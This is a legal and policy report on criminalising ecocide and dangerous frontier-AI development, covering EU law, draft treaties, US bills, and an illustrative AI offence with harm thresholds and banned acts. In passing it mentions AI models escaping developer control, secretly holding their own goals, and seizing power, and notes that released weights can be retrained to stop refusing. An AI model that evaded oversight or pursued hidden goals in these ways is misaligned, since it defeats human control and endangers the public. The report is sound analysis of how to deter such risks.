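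Under Article 12, a member state must be able to prosecute an offence if any part of it took place on its territory, if damage that forms part of the offence occurred there, or if the offender is one of its citizens. It must also cover offences on its own ships and aircraft. It may extend its jurisdiction to other offences abroad, for example those that benefit a company established in its territory or create a severe risk to its environment. If several countries could prosecute, they must agree on which will do so, with help from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates national prosecutors.

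These rules have less effect outside the EU than they seem to. The European Parliament's *Protection of the environment through criminal law* (2024), a summary of the directive, describes it as applying only to offences committed within the EU unless member states extend their jurisdiction. Article 12 is broader, because it obliges states to cover offences by their own citizens and does not limit these to the EU. But the conduct must still breach EU environmental law or national rules that implement it. These seldom apply to a mine in Brazil, so a French manager who poisoned a river there could argue that she had broken only Brazilian law.

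### Two states out of 25

Member states had until 21 May 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive. On 15 July the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 25 states that the directive binds for failing to notify it of complete measures. The exceptions were Bulgaria and Italy. The date comes from EFE's *Bruselas expedienta a España por no adoptar la ley de crímenes medioambientales*, and the list of states from the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*.

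The 23 member states include France and Belgium, even though both already had ecocide offences. The Commission gave all 23 two months to reply. If a reply does not satisfy the Commission, it can send that state a formal demand, called a reasoned opinion, and then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice.

The 23 countries may be late for reasons other than opposition to the law. Governments often miss these deadlines, and this directive requires changes to many parts of national law. Before the deadline, WWF's paper *Environmental Crime Directive* reviewed the laws of ten member states and found none fully in line with the directive. Campaigners see a chance for countries to go beyond the directive's minimum requirements, and Promise Institute Europe has written a manual for those that want to criminalise ecocide as a qualified offence.

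The directive could eventually provide the reliable figures that national ecocide laws have lacked. Member states must send the Commission their existing data on prosecutions, convictions and penalties each year, and publish a review of their statistics at least every three years.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, which has many members outside the EU, opened its *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* (2025) for signature on 3 December 2025. The convention requires each party to punish a list of offences similar to the directive's. Under Article 31, any of them becomes a "particularly serious offence" if somebody commits it intentionally and it causes destruction, or widespread and substantial damage that is irreversible or long-lasting. The damage must affect the same parts of nature as in the directive.

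The preamble to the Council of Europe's convention refers to parliamentary assembly resolutions calling for the recognition of ecocide, but the articles do not mention ecocide. The Council's official guide, *Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law*, says these offences "may be comparable to" ecocide. Stop Ecocide International's *Moldova, Portugal and the EU Sign New Council of Europe Convention* goes further, calling the disasters "tantamount to ecocide". The official wording is more accurate because the convention requires actual damage and a breach of national law.

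The convention is weaker than the directive in two ways. It lets an operator rely on a blatantly illegal permit unless the permit was obtained by fraud, corruption, extortion or coercion. If an honest but incompetent official approved a plainly unlawful mine, for example, the operator could rely on the approval. The convention also requires prison sentences to be available without setting their length, and sets no minimum for company fines.

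The convention does more than the directive to support cooperation with countries outside the EU. Parties can use it as a legal basis for extradition when they have no extradition treaty with each other. If a state refuses to extradite a suspect solely because he is its citizen, it must have jurisdiction to try him. The convention also applies during war and occupation.

By 10 August 2026, the EU and seven states (Moldova, Portugal, Latvia, Luxembourg, Sweden, Cyprus and Montenegro) had signed the Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law. None had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs ten ratifications, eight of them by members of the Council of Europe, before it takes effect.

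### Is a qualified offence easier to adopt and prove?

The directive and the 2021 definition divide the prosecutor's work differently.

| | 2021 definition | Directive's basic offences | Directive's qualified offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of existing law | Not needed if the conduct is wanton | Needed | Needed |
| Actual damage | Not needed | Not needed for most | Needed |
| State of mind | Knowledge that damage is substantially likely | Intention, or for most offences serious negligence | Intention, possibly including acceptance of likely damage |
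| Weighing damage against benefits | Needed if the conduct is lawful | Not needed | Not needed |

The qualified offence was easier to adopt. The EU went from the Commission's proposal to a final directive in about 28 months, while ICC members have barely begun to negotiate the ecocide amendment after a similar time. The comparison is a little unfair, because the EU was updating an existing law and its members are used to making laws together. But the offence's structure also helped, since governments only had to agree on heavier penalties for conduct that their own rules already forbade, not on a new standard of acceptable risk.

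Which crime is easier to prove depends on whether the disaster has happened. If the EU's rules on dangerous installations cover the executive's reservoir, she could be guilty of a basic offence while the dam still stands, because she is breaking her permit and serious damage is likely. She could face up to five years in prison, or more if national law allows it. The prosecutor could not charge the qualified offence until the dam burst. Under the 2021 definition of ecocide, he could charge the most serious crime before then, but he would have to prove that she knew severe damage was substantially likely.

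To convict her of the qualified offence after the dam burst, a prosecutor would have to prove that her conduct caused the damage. A prosecutor who cannot prove this can often still charge a basic offence under the directive.

### Would this structure suit AI?

The EU could build a similar AI offence on rules it already has. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025 to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act does not provide for prison sentences.

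A new directive could make the worst breaches criminal. The simplest offence would be releasing a powerful model without the required tests. Like the offence of illegally producing ozone-depleting gases, it would not require proof that a catastrophe was likely, so the court would not have to settle scientific disagreements about the danger. If the offence also covered serious negligence, a company could not protect itself by refusing to test.

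The qualified offence would be a much worse template for AI, because it applies only after the damage is done and the cause could be very hard to prove. If a terrorist used an AI model to help make a virus, the company's lawyers would argue that he could have found the same information elsewhere. A better law would impose the higher penalty when a developer broke a safety rule knowing that this created a grave danger, whether or not a disaster followed.

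Even then, the law's reach would depend on the rules that developers had to break. A duty to reduce serious risks leaves much more room for argument than a numerical limit on mercury in a river. The AI Act also mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, so a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use might not breach it, even if the model escaped.

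## Who has proposed an international crime of endangering humanity?

Catriona McKinnon, a British political theorist, proposed an international crime of endangering humanity's survival in 2017 and called it postericide. A separate paper proposed a crime of omnicide, limited to people who intend to destroy humanity. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover only AI, and the harshest is a bill in the US Congress under which people could be imprisoned for 20 years.

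### The gap in the existing crimes

Suppose an AI company's own tests show that its new model reliably helps users make a deadly virus. The chief executive releases the model anyway, hoping nobody will misuse it, and a terrorist group uses it to start a pandemic.

The ICC could probably try the terrorists for crimes against humanity. But the executive took no part in the attack and did not know of the group's plan, so she would almost certainly not be liable. The court's other three crimes fit even less well, because she did not want to destroy a group and was neither fighting a war nor directing a state's army.

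She would also lack the Rome Statute's default mental element, because she thought a pandemic was possible, not virtually certain. If the terrorists were caught before they released the virus, the case against her would be weaker still.

Existing law works better when somebody uses AI to commit one of the four crimes. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* (2026) considers an intelligence officer who oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. He recognises that others could misuse it, and the government later uses the system's data to round up members of one group. His guilt would be debatable, but there would be a crime that prosecutors could try to link him to.

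### Postericide

McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, defines postericide as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She adds that the conduct will probably have to be systematic, and therefore carried out by a group such as a state or a multinational company. The court would try the individuals responsible for the group's conduct.

Humanity is nearly extinct, in her sense, when a process is under way that would wipe it out if it continued. She calls such a process an extinction mechanism. Population size alone does not determine whether humanity is nearly extinct, because a few thousand people could be safe if they could reproduce reliably, while billions could be a day from death. A person commits postericide by creating an extinction mechanism or making an existing one worse. One of her examples is an American president who ignores climate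 science and wrecks the Paris Agreement, although she does not claim that he would be guilty.

McKinnon bases her argument on human security, meaning people's reliable access to such things as food, health and safety from violence. Security depends on the future as well as the present, since being safe today is worth little to someone who will be in danger tomorrow. An extinction mechanism would destroy security almost everywhere. Her argument does not depend on the loss of all future generations. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, partly because it would end all future human achievement. McKinnon accepts that views like this may be true, but doubts that international criminal law exists to protect human progress.

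McKinnon prefers to treat security as a public good that everyone needs in order to enjoy their rights, rather than as something each person owes every other person as an individual right. She wants to avoid the conclusion that people could have a duty to have babies. If nearly everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would be close to extinction within a century, and an individual right to security would create that duty.

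McKinnon then has to show that international criminal law should protect this good. The philosopher Larry May holds that international crimes generally attack people because of a group they belong to, such as a religion. Postericide fails his test because it threatens everyone alike. McKinnon rightly rejects the test, since it is hard to see why killing people indiscriminately should concern the world less than killing them selectively. She prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that international criminal law protects people from widespread or systematic violations of their basic rights. She also draws on Duff, who sees a criminal trial as a way for a community to call wrongdoers to account, and for international crimes that community is humanity.

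### How much danger, and to whom?

McKinnon does not require a precise probability of disaster. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people should stop worrying about exact probabilities, above some minimum, when three conditions hold:

- the possible losses are massive;
- people understand well how the losses would happen, and the conditions for them are building up;
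- prevention would not cost too much, given the size of the losses and the other demands on resources.

Shue's test would help a prosecutor. McKinnon mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, which comes to about 9.5% over a century. Under the 2021 definition of ecocide, the defence would insist that 0.1% was not a substantial likelihood. Under Shue's test, the choice between the annual figure and the century figure would matter much less.

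However, AI might not pass the test. McKinnon lists AI among the technological dangers for which there is "far less empirical evidence and/or reliable theoretical knowledge" than for climate change. Scientists know how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure them accumulating, but they have no comparable account of how an AI system would escape control and kill nearly everyone. The test fits better where a model helps someone make a virus, because scientists understand how pandemics spread. The downsides of prevention, which McKinnon's article does not discuss, are also in dispute, since developers would say that a delay could lose lives that AI might have saved.

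Shue's test was also meant to guide what societies should do about a danger. If a danger meets the test, that is a good reason to regulate it, but a weak basis for imprisoning someone, which requires proof of what that person knew.

McKinnon defends not requiring harm by comparing postericide to drunk driving. A prosecutor does not have to show that a particular drunk driver was likely to kill someone, only that he had more than the permitted amount of alcohol in his blood. Lawmakers set that limit using evidence of how often drivers at each level cause deaths. The comparison is flawed because a prosecutor would have to prove the danger itself in every postericide case. Police can measure alcohol without deciding how dangerous the driver was, but postericide consists of creating or worsening an extinction mechanism. Lawmakers could not set a similar limit for postericide because there are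 no past human extinctions to base it on.

She also concedes too much when she writes that international law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, because the war crime of launching a clearly excessive attack, which the ecocide panel relied on, does not require the damage to happen.

Future people are hard to count as victims of human extinction, because they would never exist. McKinnon's crime does not depend on their being victims, since an extinction mechanism harms people who are alive while it operates. Even those who die without warning are harmed, because they had already lost their security. She suggests two ways of understanding whom the offender wrongs. Present people may be answerable to future people as fellow members of humanity. Or they may be answerable to one another, because they owe it to one another to preserve just institutions for those who come later.

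The second account is stronger. If humanity died out, there would be no future people to count as victims. Even if some people survived, a reckless decision could change who was later born, and it is hard to say that the decision made people worse off if they would otherwise never have existed. Neither problem arises if the victims are already alive. Many supporters of an AI crime expect the danger within decades, so they could leave unborn people out of their argument.

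The greatest obstacle to using postericide against AI developers is probably its mental element. McKinnon says that a reckless person is conscious that the danger is impermissible and goes ahead anyway. Ordinary recklessness requires the person to be aware of the risk, but not to agree that it is unjustified. Many AI executives say that the danger is real but that it would be worse to let a less careful competitor build the technology first. An executive who sincerely believed this would not be conscious of doing anything impermissible, so on a literal reading of McKinnon's account she would not be reckless.

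Near extinction is also a very high threshold. A terrorist attack that killed fifty million people with the help of an AI model would not meet it.

McKinnon leaves several questions open, including what excuses the law should allow and how groups commit the crime. She also worries that the new offence might weaken an already fragile system, or increase the danger by making powerful people hide what they are doing. Published replies to her article are hard to find, and the idea has had far less attention than ecocide.

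### Omnicide

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a narrower crime, omnicide, which is the intentional destruction of humanity. The paper argues that omnicide is not a special case of genocide or of crimes against humanity. It also argues that the world urgently needs a separate convention, because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are developing exponentially and could let many governments, groups or individuals cause human extinction on their own.

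There are good legal reasons for a separate convention. Someone who wants to kill everybody is not targeting one of the groups that the law of genocide protects, although a prosecutor could argue that he intends to destroy all of them. Crimes against humanity cover extermination, but under the Rome Statute the attack must follow the policy of a state or organisation. A lone biologist who released a virus to end the human race might therefore fall outside both crimes. Without an amendment to the Rome Statute, a convention could also oblige its members to make omnicide a crime under their own laws, as the Genocide Convention does for genocide.

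An AI developer who hopes for a good outcome would not be guilty of omnicide. Suppose an executive believes that her next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of curing most diseases. She wants the cures and does not intend extinction, and at 10% she cannot be virtually certain of it. Yet she is knowingly exposing eight billion people to a risk that no government would let an airline take with a single passenger.

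Even in countries that treat *dolus eventualis* as a form of intent, she could say that she had gambled on avoiding extinction and had not accepted it. A law against omnicide would be useful against a doomsday cult or anyone who deliberately used an AI model to try to end humanity, but it would do almost nothing about the companies that build the models.

### A duty on governments

Other lawyers have applied existing international law to AI catastrophe without proposing a crime. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on states' duty to protect life under human rights law.

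They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and they write that most experts who warn of it call the risk unclear rather than high. Their argument requires only that the risk is not negligible and that the possible harm is enormous. The argument is weakest on the legal status of the precautionary principle, because lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content and a government could deny being bound by it.

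Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a government that failed to regulate would be in breach of its obligations, but nobody would go to prison. It would also be difficult to base a crime on the precautionary principle, because the principle is that governments should act while the evidence is still uncertain, and a criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. Druzin and colleagues' argument could still help indirectly if it persuaded governments to pass safety laws, because a later crime could punish people for breaking them.

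### Draft treaties

Several groups have written treaties that would ban dangerous AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, based on a worldwide limit on the computing power used for advanced AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about AI for more than two decades, published a longer draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would forbid member states to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the text follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It goes further than that treaty by also requiring members to help with reasonable measures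 to stop development in other countries, or at least not to obstruct them.

The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the calculations a computer makes while training a model. A training run above 10²² operations would need monitoring, and one above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵, ten times MIRI's ceiling, so the draft would forbid companies to train many models like those already on sale. MIRI wants a strict treaty partly because it fears that somebody could build a superintelligence by accident, which a ban on intentional development alone would not cover.

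Article IX of the treaty version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers, would require each member state to penalise researchers and organisations that carry out restricted research, and to pass any laws needed to do so. Individuals would therefore face punishment under national law. The penalties would have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but each state would decide whether they included prison. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could choose modest fines.

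### Bills and other criminal proposals

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a maximum sentence of 20 years, which it likens to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the sentence would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Companies would face legal action to dissolve them, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

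Because recklessness is enough, the executive who hoped to cure diseases could be convicted. The prosecutor would have to show that the system met the bill's definition or that the company had ignored the pause, but not that a catastrophe was likely, which is the hardest part of a postericide case.

The definition would also be disputed. The summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which might already describe existing models. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said that it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the sponsors' later announcement, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must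 exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. A prosecutor could probably prove that capability only with the kind of disputed expert evidence that the rest of the bill avoids.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide wrote about it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. It would be a national law, though it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

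*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers strict liability for developers whose AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, cause risks to whole societies. A developer could be guilty without intending harm or being careless. The article compares an agent that escapes its developer's control to chemicals that a factory releases into a river, since British law already imposes strict liability for some pollution. It acknowledges the objection that researchers are already trying to make their systems safe and have not managed to stop users getting around the safeguards. Strict liability might be reasonable for a fine, but in an international AI crime it would face the same objections that Killean and Robinson raised to strict liability for ecocide.

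A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would move in the other direction. It would protect the developer of a very expensive model from liability for critical harms if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

| Proposal | What it bans | State of mind | Who faces punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide | Conduct fit to bring about near extinction | Intent or recklessness | Individuals responsible for a group's conduct |
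| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intent | Individuals, with or without a state behind them |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Building superintelligence, large training runs and restricted research | Left largely to national law | Researchers and organisations |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Building or deploying superintelligence, or breaking the pause | Recklessness is enough | Company decision-makers, other individuals and companies |
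| *The AI Criminal Mastermind* | Creating agents that cause systemic risks | None | Developers |

### Why nobody has started from ecocide

None of the AI proposals seems to use ecocide as its model. MIRI and the American sponsors both used nuclear weapons instead, probably because the comparison conveys how seriously they take the danger. It also suits a total ban, because governments that regard superintelligence as a bomb can punish people for building it without having to weigh its benefits or ask how likely a disaster was. The pollution comparison in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* is closer to ecocide, but it concerns ordinary regulatory offences.

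Pearce (2025) has probably come closest to connecting AI with the ICC, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, written for Opinio Juris. Pearce, a researcher at the Australian National University, points out that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors deal mainly with governments, while private companies do most AI development. He therefore suggests learning from the ICC, which enforces international obligations against individuals. An AI treaty could borrow complementarity and the Rome Statute's detailed rules on cooperation between states, because the data centres, developers and companies involved in a violation might be in different countries.

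But Pearce does not propose a new crime for the ICC. He thinks governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court try people for dangerous AI development, and notes that many people would consider genocide far more heinous than a developer exceeding permitted limits. He prefers penalties like the EU AI Act's fines, with international oversight to stop a company from breaking the rules in one country and profiting from the result in another.

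## How could the ecocide definition be rewritten for frontier AI?

The table below adapts the 2021 definition of ecocide to frontier AI phrase by phrase. The adapted wording is this report's own illustration, and no government or campaign has proposed it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| 2021 definition | Illustrative AI version |
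|---|---|
| "unlawful or wanton acts" | An act on a short list of banned acts, or any other unlawful or wanton act in training, testing, storing or deploying a frontier model or releasing its weights |
| No limit on who can be guilty | The accused had the power, alone or with others, to stop the act |
| "committed with knowledge" | Committed with knowledge, which includes deliberately avoiding the truth |
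| "substantial likelihood" | The same, except that the banned acts need no proof of likelihood |
| "severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment" | Mass harm, meaning that more than 10,000 people die or suffer permanent injury, or more than a million people lose electricity, clean water or hospital care for over 30 days |
| "being caused by those acts" | To which the act would materially contribute |
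| Damage "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated" | Danger clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct benefits of not taking a safer course |

### How much harm is enough?

The panel's threshold would exclude very few AI harms. Death is irreversible, so a single death would count as long-term harm. An attack over the internet can cross a border in less than a second, so even a minor hack could count as widespread. The threshold would then depend entirely on the word "severe", which is vaguely defined as "very serious adverse changes, disruption or harm".

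California's SB 53 uses numerical thresholds to define "catastrophic risk". It requires the largest AI developers to assess that risk and publish how they manage it. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

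New York's RAISE Act now has the same threshold, although it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An earlier version set the figure at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage. This is sensible, because bad news can reduce a company's market value by $1 billion even when nothing has been damaged.

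These thresholds determine which risks a company has to assess and report, but they would be too low for an international crime. An ordinary airliner carries more than 50 people, and nobody treats poor aircraft maintenance as an international crime. A fixed sum is also a bad measure for a worldwide law, since $1 billion is roughly a year of economic output for Vanuatu and about twenty minutes of output for the United States.

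The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a numerical threshold. The term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A regulator can work with such a broad definition by issuing guidance and talking to companies. A criminal court could not, because a developer would have no way of knowing in advance whether, for example, a model that spread political rumours counted as a systemic risk.

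The illustrative version's threshold of 10,000 deaths is arbitrary, but it is roughly in line with OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Forecasts of deaths are seldom precise enough to distinguish 9,000 from 11,000, but a pandemic or a long failure of a national power grid would usually kill far more people than that.

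The "single incident" rule in the state laws would also exclude some serious harm. If a model helped 30 poisoners kill 40 people each, 1,200 people would die and no incident would pass the threshold. The illustrative version therefore has no such rule. It still would not cover a model that took power from governments without killing anyone or cutting off essential services. That might be the worst outcome, but it is very hard to define in terms a criminal court could apply.

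### Training, deploying and releasing weights

A developer can create danger at several stages, and what it knows and controls differs at each.

Before training, a developer can only guess what the finished model will be able to do, so it is hard to prove that the developer knew of the risk. The danger is also usually low while the model has no access to the outside world. An offence should therefore cover training only when the developer has tested an unfinished version of the model and found something alarming, or has connected the model to systems it could attack.

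A company that deploys a model usually keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users send requests to the model. The company can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model within hours. A court should therefore judge the model together with its safeguards. A model that could explain how to make nerve gas but reliably refuses may not be dangerous to offer.

A company that releases a model's weights gives up that control for good. People who download the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, often cheaply, and nobody can recall the copies. A court should judge such a release by what the model can do without its safeguards.

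SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. A crime limited to deployment in this sense would not cover a company's internal tests or careless storage that lets a thief copy the weights. The illustrative version covers both, since AI systems can do damage during tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

The phrase "being caused by those acts" also needs to change. If a terrorist uses a model to make a virus, the developer's lawyers would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. "Materially contribute", from California's SB 53, addresses this more directly. The drafters should also copy that law's exception for information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, because a model adds little danger by repeating it.

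### A 2% chance of a billion deaths

Suppose one developer releases a model that she believes has a 2% chance of killing a billion people, and another releases a model with a 70% chance of killing 20,000. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 20 million expected deaths for the first model and 14,000 for the second. Under the 2021 wording, a prosecutor could probably convict the second developer, but the first would probably go free, although she accepted more than 1,400 times as many expected deaths.

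"Substantial likelihood" is hard to stretch to cover a 2% risk. Yet a 2% risk is far from negligible if many companies take it. After 35 releases that each carried this risk, there would be about an even chance that one of them had killed a billion people.

Lawmakers could repair the definition in three ways. They could use a sliding scale, under which the required probability falls as the possible harm rises. A simple version would make it criminal to accept more than 10,000 expected deaths. They could instead set a fixed probability threshold, such as 1%, for every kind of mass harm. Or they could ban specific acts regardless of probability. The table assumes that the prosecutor can prove everything else.

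| What the developer does | Expected deaths | 2021 wording | Sliding scale | Fixed 1% | Banned acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a 70% chance of 20,000 deaths | 14,000 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if the act is listed |
| Takes a 2% chance of a billion deaths | 20 million | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if the act is listed |
| Takes a 2% chance of 20,000 deaths | 400 | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if the act is listed |
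| Takes a 0.001% chance of eight billion deaths | 80,000 | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if the act is listed |
| Releases weights after tests show expert-level help with a biological weapon, while experts dispute the odds | Unknown | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Guilty |

The sliding scale fits the moral argument best, because it accounts for both the size and the probability of a disaster. But it is hard to apply to the largest disasters. If everyone on Earth might die, a chance of one in 800,000 is enough to reach 10,000 expected deaths. Nobody can prove or disprove a chance that small, so a developer could not know whether any ambitious project was legal. Drafters could add a minimum probability of, say, 1%, but that would bring back the problem of proving a percentage.

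A fixed percentage is simpler, but it treats a 2% chance of 20,000 deaths and a 2% chance of a billion as the same crime. It also has the same problem of proof. If each release carried a 2% risk, a statistician would need about 150 releases without a disaster to rule that risk out with the usual 95% confidence. The prosecution's experts might say 2% and the defence's 0.1%, and judges would have no good reason to accept either figure beyond reasonable doubt.

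The New York legislature seems to have faced a version of this problem. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier text of the RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The final version refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", which can include unlikely disasters but sets no minimum probability. That wording may be acceptable for deciding what a company must disclose, but it is too vague for sending someone to prison.

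Governments already control some very small risks without having criminal courts measure them. American nuclear regulators have aimed to keep a reactor's chance of serious core damage below about one in 10,000 a year. The developer's 2% is 200 times as high. Engineers use such targets to write rules about pumps, valves and staffing, and an operator who breaks the rules can be punished without proof of how likely a meltdown was.

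Banning specific acts applies the same method to AI, and it is the best of the three repairs. Opinio Juris' *A Tale of Two Definitions* (2023) treats the lack of listed acts as one of the elements of the 2021 definition that need strengthening. A list should be easier to write for AI than for the environment, because far fewer activities could cause a catastrophe. An illustrative one might be:

- releasing a model's weights, or offering the model to the public without effective safeguards, after tests have shown that it gives expert-level help in making a weapon that could cause mass harm;
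- running a model without effective barriers between it and outside systems, after tests have shown that it could carry out a cyberattack causing mass harm;
- continuing to train, test or deploy a model after a government safety authority has ordered a stop because of a danger of mass harm.

A list's main weakness is that it covers only dangers someone has thought of. If the developer's 2% estimate rests on a general fear that her model might secretly have its own goals, and no test has confirmed this, she has committed no listed act and would probably go free. The general part of the illustrative offence would cover her only if the danger became substantially likely.

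States would also have to keep the list up to date, which would be slow under the ICC's amendment procedure. A separate treaty could work better. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its lists of controlled chemicals without a full amendment. In November 2019 they agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, about 20 months after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

### Proving what the developer knew

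A prosecutor would want to start with the company's own test results. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's 2025 framework, that rating applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. An executive who had signed off on the rating would find it hard to claim they thought the model was harmless.

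But the rating would not prove that harm was likely. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so the rating is also evidence that the company took precautions. A similar rating would be most damaging to a company that found the same ability and released its model without restrictions.

SB 53 would give prosecutors more documents. Large developers have to define the abilities they consider dangerous, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If they redact a published document, they must keep the original for five years.

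Executives' public estimates of the danger are weaker evidence. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%. He was talking about the technology as a whole, including competitors' models and governments' mistakes, rather than a particular release. A prosecutor could use such a remark to rebut an executive's claim never to have heard of the danger, but not to prove how likely a disaster was.

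Building the crime around these estimates would also be unfair. Suppose two executives release equally dangerous models, and one has said the risk is 25% while the other has always called it zero. A legal standard based on personal belief could convict the frank one and acquit the other. The illustrative offence depends instead on whether the accused knew certain facts, such as test results.

When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its testing of AI models, he pointed out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If such warnings regularly helped plaintiffs and prosecutors, companies would probably stop making them, and the public would lose useful information.

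Companies might also stop testing, which is the most serious objection to a knowledge requirement. Drafters can only partly answer it.

The definition could include a rule against wilful blindness. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if she believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning it. Under such a rule, an executive who cancelled a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities because early results looked bad would count as knowing what the test would have shown. However, the rule would not cover an executive who never thought about biological weapons.

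For her, national law needs a duty to test, backed by the lesser offence of releasing a model without the required tests. Illinois has made a start with a law that requires independent safety audits from the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers. The international offence should also make clear that a developer who finds a danger, stops and reports it commits no crime.

### Cures for disease and careless rivals

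Suppose a model has a 30% chance of helping terrorists kill a million people, but its developer argues that it will also lead to cures that save two million lives a year. If judges compared the deaths with the lives saved, the benefits would be larger after a year, and releasing the model would not count as "wanton".

The comparison is misleading if the developer could have made the model safer. Suppose a week's work on safeguards would have removed most of the danger. By releasing the model at once, she gains a week of earlier cures, or about 38,000 lives, but accepts a danger of a million deaths, or 300,000 if judges multiply by the probability. Either figure is clearly excessive relative to the benefit. The illustrative version therefore weighs the danger against the benefits of "not taking a safer course". She might also have given the model only to vetted medical researchers, which would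 have kept most of the benefit without giving terrorists access to the model.

California makes a similar comparison in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state weighs the potential harm against the social value of unsafe testing, not of AI in general, and argues that the harm is greater.

The words "concrete and direct", borrowed from the war crime in Article 8, would exclude vague promises. A developer could cite a drug that her model had designed and doctors were already testing on patients, but not a general expectation that AI will one day cure cancer.

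The claim that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same model shows only that the harm might have happened anyway, which is not a benefit. Courts do not usually acquit a getaway driver because the robbers could have hired someone else. The claim also often overlooks that the rival may release its model regardless, so that a second release adds to the risk. If two companies each release a model with an independent 30% chance of disaster, the combined chance is 51%. If the more careful company's model carries only a 10% chance, the combined chance is 37%, which is still worse than the 30% from the rival's model alone.

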